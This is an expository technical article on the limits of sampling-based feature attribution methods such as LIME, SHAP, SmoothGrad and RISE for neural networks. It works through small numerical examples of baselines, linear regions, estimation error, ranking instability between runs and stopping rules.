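# Limits of Sampling-Based Feature Attribution in Describing a Neural Network's Local Behaviour

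## What does it mean to describe a network's behaviour near one input?

Sampling-based feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model, such as a neural network's reading of one X-ray or estimate of one borrower's risk. A program makes many randomly altered copies of the input, runs the model on each copy, and scores each part of the input by how the outputs change. LIME, SHAP and RISE are well-known examples. These methods don't require access to the model's internals, so anyone who can run a model can use them, and people commonly read the scores as a description of how the model behaves near that input.

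"Around" and "behaves" can each mean more than one thing, though, and for a neural network the differences can be large.

### The model, the input and its neighbourhood

Here, a trained model is a function f that takes an input x, a list of numbers, and returns a number f(x). A network that chooses among several classes returns one number for each class, and an explanation deals with one of these numbers at a time. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses two examples that cover most of what follows. In the first, a lender's model takes an applicant's record and returns the probability that she will default, and the applicant wants to know whether a higher credit score would lower that probability. In the second, a medical model takes an X-ray and returns the probability of disease, and its developers want to know whether a watermark on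 the image affects the result.

A feature attribution is a list of scores, one for each feature, or part of the input. For the loan, the features are the table columns for income, debts and credit score. For the X-ray, they could be single pixels, but an image has so many that some methods group them into segments, say 64 patches. A query is one run of the model on a chosen input, and a perturbation is the change made to the input before that run.

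Some perturbations change a number slightly, for instance a credit score from 640 to 652. Others hide features altogether, and a mask, which is a list of zeros and ones, records which features are hidden. The network still needs a value for every feature, so a baseline replaces each hidden one. The baseline might be a grey patch, a blurred copy of the image, the average income in the training data, or the income of another random applicant. The choice of baseline affects the scores. Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, point out that a grey baseline leaves an already grey part of the image unchanged. The output then stays the same, and the part looks unimportant however much the network depends on it.

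The remaining thing to specify is the neighbourhood, the set of inputs the claim covers. Bilodeau and colleagues let the feature of interest take any value within a fixed distance δ of its current value. Fel and colleagues use a ball, which contains every input whose total distance from x is at most a radius ε. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe locality by a distribution of random noise around x, which makes some nearby inputs more likely than others. Such a rule for drawing perturbed inputs is a sampling distribution, and it adds weights to the inputs in a neighbourhood. The largest output in a neighbourhood can be defined without weights, but an average requires someone to choose them.

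### Slope, average and largest response

Suppose the lender's network gives an applicant a 20 percent chance of default, and we vary only her credit score, by up to 50 points either way. Within 5 points of her present score, the prediction stays at 20 percent. Beyond that, it falls by 0.1 percentage points for each point gained and rises by the same amount for each point lost. Between 30 and 32 points above her present score, however, the prediction jumps by as much as 40 percentage points and then drops back.

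Three figures, all correct, describe how this network responds to credit score near this applicant. The slope at her own input is zero. The average slope over the 100-point range is −0.09 percentage points per point, since the prediction goes from 24.5 percent at one end to 15.5 percent at the other. The spike doesn't affect this average, because its rise and fall cancel. The largest prediction in the range is 57.4 percent, at 31 points up. Somebody who had only one of these figures could not work out the other two.

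An applicant who can change her record only slightly needs the slope, because its sign shows which way to move. Bilodeau and colleagues describe the task as deciding whether increasing or decreasing the feature would help her more. But the slope describes only very small changes. Here it is zero, yet gaining 40 points would lower her predicted risk to 16.5 percent, so a zero slope does not mean that credit score is irrelevant. If she expects a change of that size, she needs the model's output at the score she can reach, which a single query would supply.

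In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) define precisely when an explanation is informative. For the slope at x, they compare the set of all differentiable functions that match the model's prediction at x with the set of those that also match its slope there. The slope is informative if the second set is less complex than the first (roughly, if its members are less able to fit random labels). Without further assumptions about the model, the two sets are equally complex. The slope becomes informative only if one already knows that the model's slopes are low and change slowly. The researchers have in mind uses such as loan decisions, and they doubt that current local explanations could satisfy Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which deals with the right to an explanation.

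The developer who is debugging the X-ray model wants to know whether the watermark affects the output over a range of variations of the picture. A slope would only describe the effect of making the watermark very slightly darker on this one image. She can start instead by comparing the outputs with the watermark visible and hidden, repeating the comparison with other parts of the image hidden or visible, and averaging the differences. A large average effect is good evidence that the network depends on the watermark. A small one is weaker evidence that it does not, because the watermark could raise the output in half of the variations and lower it in the other half.

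Neither figure is enough for a safety engineer who has to rule out harmful outputs, since a single input in the neighbourhood that produces one would prove her wrong. She needs the largest response, or at least an upper bound on it. Fel and colleagues write this requirement as a minimum and a maximum that hold for f(x + δ) for every perturbation δ of size at most ε. An adversarial example, a tiny change of input that flips a model's decision, is a failure of this kind. Averages are a poor guide to such failures. In the loan example, the spike raises the average prediction over the range only from 20 percent to 20.4 percent.

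Han and colleagues work out a simple connection between the slope and the average. If we add Gaussian noise to x, take the slope of f at each noisy copy, and average the slopes, the result approaches the slope at x itself as the noise gets narrower. We can therefore move from one description to the other by changing only the width of the noise, and each width can give a different attribution.

### Why the slope can change so suddenly

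The spike in the loan example may look contrived, but a very common type of network can produce it with three units. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) takes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, passes the result on if it is positive, and otherwise outputs zero. Write t for the number of points gained. Then

40 × [ReLU(t − 30) − 2 ReLU(t − 31) + ReLU(t − 32)]

is zero up to t = 30, climbs to 40 at t = 31, returns to zero at t = 32 and stays there. Every piece of it is a straight line. The same holds for a whole network of such units: as long as none of them switches on or off, the network is one linear formula with one fixed slope. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, describe the resulting geometry. Flat-sided regions fill the input space, the network is linear inside each region, and it bends only at the boundaries between them. The number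 of regions grows exponentially with the number of input features.

These regions can be tiny. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, trained a small four-layer network that recognised handwritten digits with 98 percent accuracy, then computed the distance from each test image to the nearest boundary. Each of the 10,000 test images lay in a different linear region. The median distance to a boundary, measured across all pixels together, was 0.0006, and the largest was 0.0091. When they trained the network to enlarge its regions, the median rose to 0.0092 with no loss of accuracy, so the regions are small partly because of ordinary training. A nearby boundary does not necessarily mean a large change of slope, because one unit among hundreds may contribute very little.

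*Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (Özkan and Hirsch, 2026) counts the bends between cases in a breast-cancer data set with 30 features per patient, using a network with two layers of 64 units. Along a straight line from a benign case to a malignant one, units switched on or off about 71 times on average before training. Training raised this count by 18.6 percent. On lines between two cases of the same class, it lowered the count by more than a fifth, so bends became relatively more common on the lines along which the diagnosis has to change. Practically every switch changed the slope of the output. This is one small data set, and the numbers may differ for deeper networks and other data, but the slope at one end of such a line clearly cannot be assumed to hold along the rest of it.

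### Three ways to be wrong

A sampled attribution can mislead in three ways, and they respond very differently to extra computation.

Estimation error, the familiar kind, is the gap between a sampling method's score after a finite number of queries and its target value, the number the score would approach if the queries continued forever. It arises because the samples are random, and it tends to shrink as more are drawn. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the standard rate for one common scheme, in which the variance of the score is proportional to 1/M, where M is the number of random samples. The typical error therefore falls as 1/√M, so four times as many samples halve it and a hundred times as many cut it to a tenth. A long run can still have a larger error than a short one by chance, but its expected squared error is always smaller.

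Even when sampling brings a score close to its target value, that target may not be the one the user's question calls for. Sarpong and Commey give an example that can be checked by hand. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂, and consider the output at (1, 1), which is 1. With (0, 0) as the baseline, changing either feature alone to 1 leaves the product at 0, and changing the other then brings it to 1. Averaged over the two possible orders, each feature gets a score of ½. With (1, 0) as the baseline, x₁ already has its final value and the whole change comes from x₂, so the scores are 0 and 1. The model, input and output are the same in both cases. Both sets of scores are calculated without sampling, so their disagreement is not due to estimation error and more queries would not reduce it.

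Han and colleagues prove that no method that approximates the model by a simpler one, such as a linear formula, can have a target that suits everyone. However well the approximation fits in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the distance between the model and the best simple formula for the whole input space. That distance is zero if the model is itself linear. For a network with many bends it can be large, and then the user has to choose which neighbourhood she cares about before sampling begins.

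The remaining error comes from unreached regions, the parts of the neighbourhood where no query fell. An X-ray divided into 64 segments has 2⁶⁴ possible masks, more than 10¹⁹, as Fel and colleagues note. Trying them all at a million queries per second would take over 500,000 years, and each additional segment doubles that time, so any practical run leaves nearly all of the masks untried.

A small sample can be enough to estimate an average. A pollster can estimate a country's vote from a few thousand people, and a few thousand masks can likewise give a good estimate of an average over 10¹⁹ of them. But the same sample may be nearly worthless as evidence about the largest response. In the loan example, the spike takes up 2 percent of one feature's range, so 100 random queries would miss it about 13 percent of the time, and a few hundred more would almost certainly find it. If the spike appeared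 only when five features were each within such a window at the same time, a random query would hit it about once in 300 million tries. Doubling the number of queries roughly doubles the chance of a hit, but each additional feature with its own 2 percent window divides that chance by 50. A million queries would miss the five-feature spike more than 99 percent of the time, and missing it would not make their estimate of the average any worse.

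## How do sampling methods turn queries into a ranking of features?

Sampling methods differ in how they alter the input and in what they calculate from the outputs. Most hide features. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) covers 26 such methods and shows that three choices define each one: how to remove a feature, which aspect of the model's behaviour to measure, and how to summarise the measurements. Two methods can therefore hide the same sets of features and still return different scores.

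A small example makes the differences easy to check. Suppose an input has three features, and z₁, z₂ and z₃ are each 1 if the feature is visible and 0 if the baseline has replaced it. The model's output is

f(z) = 2·z₁ + z₂·z₃.

Feature 1 adds 2 whenever it is visible. Features 2 and 3 together add 1, but only when both are visible. The output is 3 for the complete input and 0 for the baseline. There are only eight masks, so a reader can calculate by hand what each method would return with unlimited queries.

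### Hiding one region at a time

Occlusion is the simplest method. It hides one feature, leaves the rest alone, and records the drop:

score of feature i = f(x) − f(x with feature i hidden).

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square over photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. When the face was covered but the ball was visible, the network's top answer changed to "tennis ball".

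The method needs one query for each position of the square and one for the original image. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used a square 64 pixels wide that moved 8 pixels at a time, which gives 441 positions on an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The method has no random step, so a second run gives the same scores.

In the three-feature example, hiding feature 1 lowers the output from 3 to 1, and hiding either of the others lowers it from 3 to 2. The scores are therefore 2, 1 and 1. They add up to 4, although the output is 3, because the model adds 1 only when features 2 and 3 are both visible, and both of their scores include that 1. If the model instead added 1 when at least one of the two was visible, hiding either alone would change nothing and both would score zero. This could happen with a radiograph that has two identical watermarks, where only hiding both at once would reveal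 that they matter.

### LIME: a linear formula fitted to random masks

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed hiding many features at once and fitting a simple formula to the outputs. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe how the standard software does this for a picture:

1. Divide the picture into d segments of similar colour. The baseline for each segment is its own average colour.
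2. Draw n random masks, 1,000 by default, keeping each segment with probability one half.
3. Run the network on the n masked pictures.
4. Give each result a weight that is larger the closer its mask is to the complete picture.
5. Fit a linear formula g(z) = β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + β_d·z_d to the weighted results. The coefficients β₁ to β_d are the scores, and the user usually sees the five segments with the largest positive ones.

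The fit minimises the weighted squared error

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²),

where the sum covers the sampled masks, D is the distance between the altered input and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the number of non-zero scores to K, since nobody can read an explanation with hundreds of entries. They first select K features with the lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, and then refit the formula with those K alone. In their image example K was 10. The default image software skips the selection and applies a mild penalty that shrinks all coefficients slightly.

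The time an explanation takes depends mostly on how fast the model runs. Ribeiro and colleagues report that 5,000 queries to a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one prediction of the Inception image network took about ten minutes. They also point out that the presence or absence of image segments cannot explain some predictions, such as a model labelling sepia-toned photographs "retro", however many queries are run.

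If we use each of the eight masks in the three-feature example once, with equal weight, each feature's coefficient is the average output with the feature visible minus the average with it hidden. The coefficient is 2.25 − 0.25 = 2 for feature 1 and 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 for features 2 and 3. The fitted formula, −0.25 + 2z₁ + 0.5z₂ + 0.5z₃, is off by exactly 0.25 on every mask because no linear formula can reproduce a product.

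LIME's default weights change the scores to about 2.01, 0.77 and 0.77. They give more weight to masks close to the complete input, where removing feature 2 or 3 lowers the output by a full point. If the weights fell off more and more steeply, the scores would approach the occlusion scores of 2, 1 and 1.

The weights matter less when an image has many segments. If there are 100 segments and each stays visible with probability one half, almost every mask hides between 35 and 65 of them, so hardly any samples are close enough to the original image to get a much larger weight than the rest. The 2016 paper instead draws the number of visible features at random first, which does produce some nearly complete inputs. Garreau and Mardaoui ran LIME on a detector that returns 1 if every pixel in a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. When the shape lay across p segments, each of them scored about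 1/2^(p−1). With five segments, each would score about 0.06, although hiding any one of them would change the output from 1 to 0.

### C-LIME and SmoothGrad: noise instead of masks

Hiding makes sense for words and image segments. For a table column such as income, a small change is often more natural. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, study a version of LIME for such features, which they call Continuous LIME or C-LIME. It draws n copies of the input with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every feature, runs the model on each copy, and fits a linear formula by ordinary least squares:

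minimise (1/n) Σ (f(a) − g(a))² over all linear formulas g,

where a runs over the noisy copies. The slopes of g are the scores. C-LIME uses no closeness weights, since Gaussian noise already places most copies near the input, and no limit on the number of non-zero scores. A fit of this kind has no unique answer with fewer than d + 1 copies, so a patient record with 30 features needs at least 31, and in practice considerably more.

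SmoothGrad also adds Gaussian noise, but it averages the model's slopes instead of fitting a line to its outputs:

score = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x + εᵢ).

Here ∇f is the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to every feature, and εᵢ is the noise in the i-th copy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues introduced the method in *SmoothGrad* (2017) because the gradient at a single image tends to look like scattered dots. They gradually changed a photograph into a slightly noisy version that no human could tell apart from the original. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the slopes for a single pixel changed substantially. Such jumps are consistent with the tiny linear regions that Lee and colleagues measured in networks of this type.

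For photographs, Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values. They saw little change in the picture beyond 50 noisy copies. This number is small partly because one gradient computation returns the slopes for all pixels at once. But they judged the results by eye because they had no correct answer to compare them with, and the order of the pixels can still be shifting after the picture stops changing visibly. For ordinary photographs they also display absolute values, so a pixel that strongly lowers the class score ranks beside one that strongly raises it.

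In the loan example, the slope at the applicant's own credit score was zero. With noise of 10 points, SmoothGrad's average settles near −0.06 percentage points per point gained, because most noisy copies fall outside the flat stretch. In about 3 percent of runs of 50 copies, at least one copy lands on the narrow spike. The slope on the spike's rising side is about +40, so a single copy there adds 0.8 to the average. This changes the average from −0.06 to roughly +0.74, and the applicant would then read that a higher credit score raises her risk.

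Noise can also produce inputs that could not exist, such as a pixel darker than black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining speckle in SmoothGrad pictures to these samples and, in a simple experiment, measured an out-of-range share of up to 12.6 percent. C-LIME draws its copies in the same way as SmoothGrad. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with the same noise, SmoothGrad and C-LIME approach the same scores as the number of copies grows.

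### Shapley values: features in random order

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its members. In feature attribution, it is a feature's average effect on the output when features become visible one after another in random order. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, give the formula

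φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ],

where S runs over every set of features that does not contain i, |S| is its size, and f(S) is the output with only the features in S visible. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

In the three-feature example, feature 1 adds 2 in every order. Feature 2 adds 1 if feature 3 is already visible and 0 otherwise, and feature 3 comes before it in half of the orders. The Shapley values are therefore 2, 0.5 and 0.5. Unlike the occlusion scores, they add up to 3, the difference between the outputs for the complete input and the baseline. Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only scores with this property and two others: a missing feature scores zero, and if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much in every combination, that feature's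 score doesn't fall.

The equal-weight linear fit gave the same three numbers as the Shapley values only because this model has no interactions among more than two features. For an output of z₁·z₂·z₃, the Shapley values are one third each, while the linear fit gives one quarter each.

Permutation sampling follows the definition directly. A program draws a random order, starts from the baseline, makes the features visible one at a time, and credits each with the change it causes. It averages the credits over many orders. In the example, the order 1, 2, 3 gives features 1, 2 and 3 credits of 2, 0 and 1, and the reverse order gives them 2, 1 and 0. The average over these two orders is 2, 0.5 and 0.5, which is already exact.

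Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove that any one order of the features, together with its reverse, gives exact Shapley values if features interact at most in pairs. Interactions among larger groups need more orders. In one of their tests with five features, two interacted only with each other, and the other three interacted in a more complicated way. A single order and its reverse scored the pair exactly, but gave two of the other three features scores of 1.48 and 0.34 when their true values were 0.60 and 0.78, which reversed their ranking.

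KernelSHAP reaches the same target through regression. It fits a linear formula to masked inputs, as LIME does, but a mask with k of d features visible has the weight

(d − 1) / [ C(d, k) · k · (d − k) ],

where C(d, k) is the number of masks of that size. With ten features, a mask that shows one or nine of them weighs 70 times as much as a mask that shows five. The weights are symmetric: an almost empty input counts as much as an almost complete one, whereas LIME's weights favour the complete end. At k = 0 and k = d the weight is infinite, so the formula has to match the outputs for the baseline and the complete input exactly. Lundberg and Lee prove that the coefficients are the Shapley values if the fit includes every mask. In practice, a program draws masks with probabilities proportional to the weights and solves the regression on that sample.

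Sample counts are not directly comparable between methods, because one sample takes a different number of queries in each. Mayer and Wüthrich count two queries for a KernelSHAP mask and its complement (the mask that shows only the features the first one hides), and 2d for an order of the d features and its reverse. For a picture with 64 segments, 1,024 queries are enough for 512 pairs of masks or 8 pairs of orders. In their test with ten features, permutation sampling was more precise per sample, but KernelSHAP was more precise for the same number of queries.

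The baseline can multiply the number of queries. If the baseline is a single average record, each mask takes one query. If it is a set of 100 records from the training data, the program fills in the hidden features from each record in turn and averages the outputs, so a thousand masks take 100,000 queries.

### RISE, Sobol and HSIC: statistics of the masked outputs

RISE involves neither a linear formula nor an order. Petsiuk and colleagues score each pixel by the average output over the masks that leave it visible:

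S(pixel) = E[ f(x ⊙ M) | M(pixel) = 1 ] ≈ (1/(N·p)) Σ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(pixel).

M is a random mask, ⊙ multiplies each pixel by its mask value, N is the number of masks, and p is the probability that a pixel is visible. A pixel scores high if the masks that show it tend to produce high outputs.

Petsiuk and colleagues make each mask from a grid of 7 by 7 cells. They set each cell to 0 or 1 with equal probability, enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the image with soft transitions between cells, and cut out an image-sized piece at a random position. They avoid masking each pixel independently because they warn that such slight changes can make a network's outputs vary widely, and because an image of 224 by 224 pixels would have 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ possible masks. The smaller grid has 2⁴⁹ possible patterns, about 560 trillion, each of which can sit in many positions. They used 4,000 masks for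 the network VGG16 and 8,000 for the deeper ResNet50, numbers they chose by trial. Some of their maps were still noisy, especially for objects of varying sizes.

In the three-feature example, the average output is 2.25 with feature 1 visible and 1.5 with feature 2 or feature 3 visible. The average over all eight masks is 1.25, so a feature with no influence would score 1.25 rather than zero. RISE scores can therefore rank features, but their size means little until this overall average is subtracted. Garreau and Mardaoui show that if the closeness weights are all equal, LIME's coefficient is exactly twice the difference between the average with the feature visible and the overall average. In the example, the coefficient is 2 × (2.25 − 1.25) = 2 for feature 1 and 2 × (1.5 − 1.25) = 0.5 for each of the other two. RISE and equal-weight LIME therefore always produce the same ranking if they use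 the same segments, the same baseline and unlimited masks at p = ½.

Fel and colleagues mention two related methods that replace the average with another statistic. The Sobol method uses masks that can dim a region partly as well as hide it, and bases the score on how much of the variation in the output the region accounts for. One standard measure of this, the total Sobol index, is

Tᵢ = E[ Var(f | all features except i) ] / Var(f),

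the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, when only feature i can still vary. For the eight masks of the example it gives 0.84, 0.11 and 0.11. HSIC, short for Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures the statistical dependence between a region's visibility and the output, using masks that either show or hide a region. Neither statistic can be negative. A watermark that raises the probability of disease and one that lowers it equally can thus receive the same score.

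### When four masks miss a pair

So far the example has used all eight masks. Suppose a program draws only four at random, keeping each feature with probability one half. A single mask keeps both features 2 and 3 with probability 0.25, so the probability that none of the four does is 0.75⁴, or about 32 percent. In that case every output equals 2·z₁, just as it would if the model ignored features 2 and 3.

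For instance, the program might draw the masks 100, 010, 101 and 000, where each digit is the state of one feature. The outputs are 2, 0, 2 and 0. An equal-weight linear fit then gives scores of 2, 0 and 0 and reproduces all four outputs, so testing the fit on its own samples would not expose the mistake. The RISE formula gives 2, 0 and 1. Feature 3 gets half the score of feature 1 only because it was visible in one of the two masks that showed feature 1.

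These are estimation errors, and more masks would correct them. With 20 random masks, the chance of missing the pair falls to 0.3 percent. But if an effect appears only when ten particular segments are visible together, LIME's default of 1,000 masks misses it about 38 percent of the time.

KernelSHAP is partly protected against this accident because it always queries the complete input. The output there is 3, so the scores must add up to 3, and fitting the masks 100, 010 and 101 under that condition gives scores of 2, 0.5 and 0.5. The condition does not help with an effect that appears only when some features are visible and others hidden, because such an effect changes neither the output for the complete input nor the output for the baseline.

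### The methods side by side

Only SmoothGrad needs more than the model's outputs.

| Method | What it perturbs | What it averages or compares | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | One region at a time, replaced by a baseline | Output before and after hiding the region; no averaging | Outputs |
| LIME | Random sets of segments or words, replaced by a baseline | Squared errors of a linear formula, weighted by closeness to the input | Outputs |
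| C-LIME | All features at once, through Gaussian noise | Squared errors of a linear formula, with equal weights | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | All features at once, through Gaussian noise | Gradients at the noisy copies | Gradients |
| Permutation sampling | Features made visible one by one in random order | Change in output as each feature becomes visible | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Random sets of features, replaced by a baseline | Squared errors of a linear formula with Shapley weights, exact at both ends | Outputs |
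| RISE | Random soft-edged areas of the image, darkened | Outputs of the masks that leave the pixel visible | Outputs |
| Sobol | Regions dimmed by varying amounts | Variance of the output that involves the region | Outputs |
| HSIC | Random sets of regions, hidden or visible | Statistical dependence between the region's visibility and the output | Outputs |

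## Why do repeated runs rank features differently, and when can sampling stop?

Two runs of LIME or KernelSHAP on the same model and input draw different samples, so they return slightly different scores, which can change the ranking. If the target values of two features are 0.31 and 0.30, an error of 0.02 in either score can put them in the wrong order. A user who sees only the ranking can't tell that the two values were nearly equal.

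### Close scores change places

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, demonstrate this with a model whose correct ranking is obvious:

output = x₁ + 0.75·x₂ + 0.70·x₃.

In one experiment, the lasso selected features one at a time, using 1,000 samples of three independent, normally distributed features. Feature 1 always came first, but feature 3 came ahead of feature 2 in about 20 percent of runs, even though the model was linear and its outputs contained no noise.

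At each step, the lasso picks the feature that correlates most strongly with the part of the output that the formula does not yet explain. For features 2 and 3, these correlations differ by 0.05. With 1,000 samples, the measured difference varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.057, so it should come out negative about 19 percent of the time, close to the observed rate. In general,

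probability of a swap ≈ Φ(−g·√n / s),

where g is the gap between the two target values, n is the number of samples, s measures how much single samples vary (about 1.8 here), and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

Because the formula multiplies the gap by √n, ranking two features with half the gap between them takes four times as many samples for the same reliability. In this example, going from 1,000 to 4,000 samples lowers the swap rate from 19 to about 4 percent. If the gap were half as large, at 0.025, 4,000 samples would only lower the rate to 19 percent.

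When two features have exactly the same Shapley value, a sampling program that prints a ranking still has to put one above the other, and chance can decide which, however many queries the program makes. In the three-feature example f(z) = 2·z₁ + z₂·z₃, features 2 and 3 both have a Shapley value of 0.5.

Selecting only a few features makes small differences look larger. Suppose the fifth and sixth features have target values of 0.101 and 0.099, and the user sees the top five. One run may show the fifth and omit the sixth, and the next may do the opposite, even though their target values differ by only 0.002. Zhou and colleagues point out that the lasso can also select an irrelevant feature early on, when most of the true effects are still unexplained and the feature correlates with them by chance.

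### How much do repeated runs disagree?

In their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues explained one case from a breast-cancer data set with 30 features per patient. The model was a random forest of 500 decision trees with about 95 percent accuracy. They ran LIME 100 times with 1,000 samples each and kept the top five features from each run. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order changed between runs.

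The Jaccard index measures this disagreement by dividing the number of features that two lists share by the number that appear in either. Identical lists score 1, and two lists of five that share four features score 4/6, or 0.67. Across pairs of runs from a set of 20, the average score for the most important feature was 0.61. The same two features took the top two places in every run, so this average means that one ranked first in 15 runs and the other in 5.

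The experiment used a random forest, but the disagreement comes from the random draw of samples, so it affects explanations of neural networks too. The amount of disagreement depends on the model and the number of inputs. Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on a small network with hidden layers of 12 and 8 units, a support vector machine classifier, and a recurrent network that predicts sepsis from 24 hourly readings of 25 measurements (600 inputs). The table gives average Jaccard indices over 20 runs. S-LIME, their modified version of LIME, can increase the number of samples up to a limit.

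| Model and case | Inputs | LIME, first feature | LIME, top five | S-LIME, top five | S-LIME sample limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, breast cancer | 30 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 10,000 |
| Small network, breast cancer | 30 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 10,000 |
| Support vector machine, breast cancer | 30 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 100,000 |
| Recurrent network, sepsis patient 1 | 600 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 100,000 |
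| Recurrent network, sepsis patient 2 | 600 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 100,000 |

For the first sepsis patient, two LIME runs typically shared only about two of their five features. The random-forest case in the table was less stable than most. LIME scored 0.59 for its top five features, compared with an average of 0.80 across 50 breast-cancer cases.

KernelSHAP has the same problem. Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023), in *Shaping Up SHAP*, ran it 20 times on one record from a 16-feature data set of dried beans, using 200 masks and keeping four features in each run. They report a Jaccard overlap of 0.74. Their formula divides the number of features common to all runs by the number that appear in any run. That cannot give 0.74 for lists of four, so the figure is presumably an average over pairs of runs. If so, and if no pair differed by more than one feature, about two thirds of the pairs differed.

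### When to stop

S-LIME tests each choice as LIME makes it. It works as follows:

1. Draw n samples and begin selecting features with the lasso.
2. At each step, measure the gap between the two strongest remaining candidates.
3. Accept the stronger one if the gap exceeds Z·√(2v/n), where v is the estimated variance of one sample's contribution to the gap and Z is 1.645 for a 5 percent risk.
4. Otherwise, increase the number of samples to n·(Z/Zₚ)², where Zₚ is the measured gap divided by √(2v/n), and start again.

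The factor of 2 accounts for random error in both runs, since the test checks whether a second run would produce the same ranking. For features 2 and 3 of the linear model, a measured gap of 0.05 requires about 7,000 samples, which gives a swap rate of about 1 percent.

The 5 percent risk applies to a single comparison. A list of five features requires five choices, so the risk that at least one would change can be as high as 25 percent. Testing again after each increase in n also makes it more likely that a wrong choice will pass by luck. Zhou and colleagues describe a stricter version of the test that compares the leading candidate with all the others, but they did not use it in their experiments because they saw no loss of performance without it.

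If two features are nearly tied, the required number of samples can become very large, so S-LIME limits how many it draws. Once it reaches the limit, it makes one last selection without testing. In the random-forest case, two features remained candidates for fifth place even with a limit of 10,000 samples. A user therefore needs to know whether S-LIME stopped because the tests passed or because it reached the limit.

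For Shapley values, Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, describe a stopping rule that they adapted from Covert and Lee's work of 2021. Their software draws some masks, estimates the scores, and then uses the bootstrap: it repeatedly redraws from the masks it already has and recalculates the scores to see how much they vary. Sampling stops when

largest standard deviation of any score / (highest score − lowest score) < t.

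Covert and Lee suggested t = 0.01. In an example with seven features that predict daily bicycle rentals, Jullum and colleagues used t = 0.02, and the program stopped after 90 of the 128 possible masks.

This rule compares the uncertainty with the whole range of scores, so it can be met even when the order of neighbouring features is uncertain. On one day in the bicycle example, after 40 masks, temperature had a score of −244 rentals and "feels-like" temperature −226. That day's scores spanned about 2,260 rentals, so the rule would allow a standard deviation of 45, although these two scores differ by only 18. With independent errors with that standard deviation, the two features would swap places in about 39 percent of runs.

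The software also explains many predictions together and applies the threshold to their median, so almost half can still be above the threshold when sampling stops. Its standard deviations cover only the choice of masks, not the error from filling in the hidden features with random values.

The simplest check is to repeat the whole explanation and compare the results. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) propose two measures for this in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common. The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) measures how often the 95 percent confidence intervals for the same feature's score overlap between runs. They tried both on a credit model trained on Italian loan data. Running LIME ten times and calculating the indices took about 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop.

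A low VSI indicates that the list of features depends on the draw. A high CSI is less informative because it can be close to its maximum while the scores are still too imprecise to rank. If the confidence intervals are correct and equally wide, two of them overlap about 99.4 percent of the time whether a run uses 100 samples or 100,000, because smaller samples produce wider intervals.

The user has to decide which differences matter before any of these rules can give a sensible stopping point. To establish that income is among the five most important features, she needs a reliable gap between income and the sixth-ranked feature, and the order of the top four doesn't matter. If that gap is still small compared with its standard deviation when the sampling budget runs out, she can report a tie.

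### Reducing the randomness

Choosing masks more systematically can also make runs agree, without adding samples. Kelodjou and colleagues group KernelSHAP's masks into layers. Layer 1 contains every mask that shows or hides exactly one feature, layer 2 every mask that shows or hides exactly two, and so on. With 15 features, the first three layers contain 30, 210 and 910 masks. Given a budget of 1,200 masks, the standard software uses all of layers 1 and 2, then draws the other 960 at random from all the remaining layers. Their version, ST-SHAP, also uses all of layer 3 and draws only the last 50 at random, from layer 4.

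When the budget exactly completes a layer, as 240 or 1,150 masks would in this case, no masks are chosen at random, so every run returns the same scores. For an email data set with 57 features, however, completing the first three layers would take 61,826 masks.

Using layer 1 alone takes much less computation, with only two masks per feature. Each feature's score is the average of two effects, adding the feature to the baseline and removing it from the complete input. All scores are then shifted by the same amount so that they have the correct sum. This gives the exact Shapley values for the three-feature example, but not for a model with four features whose output is z₁·z₂·z₃, which ignores feature 4. Before the shift, the scores are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. They add up to 1.5 instead of 1, so each score drops by 0.125, and feature 4 gets −0.125 instead of the correct 0 in every run.

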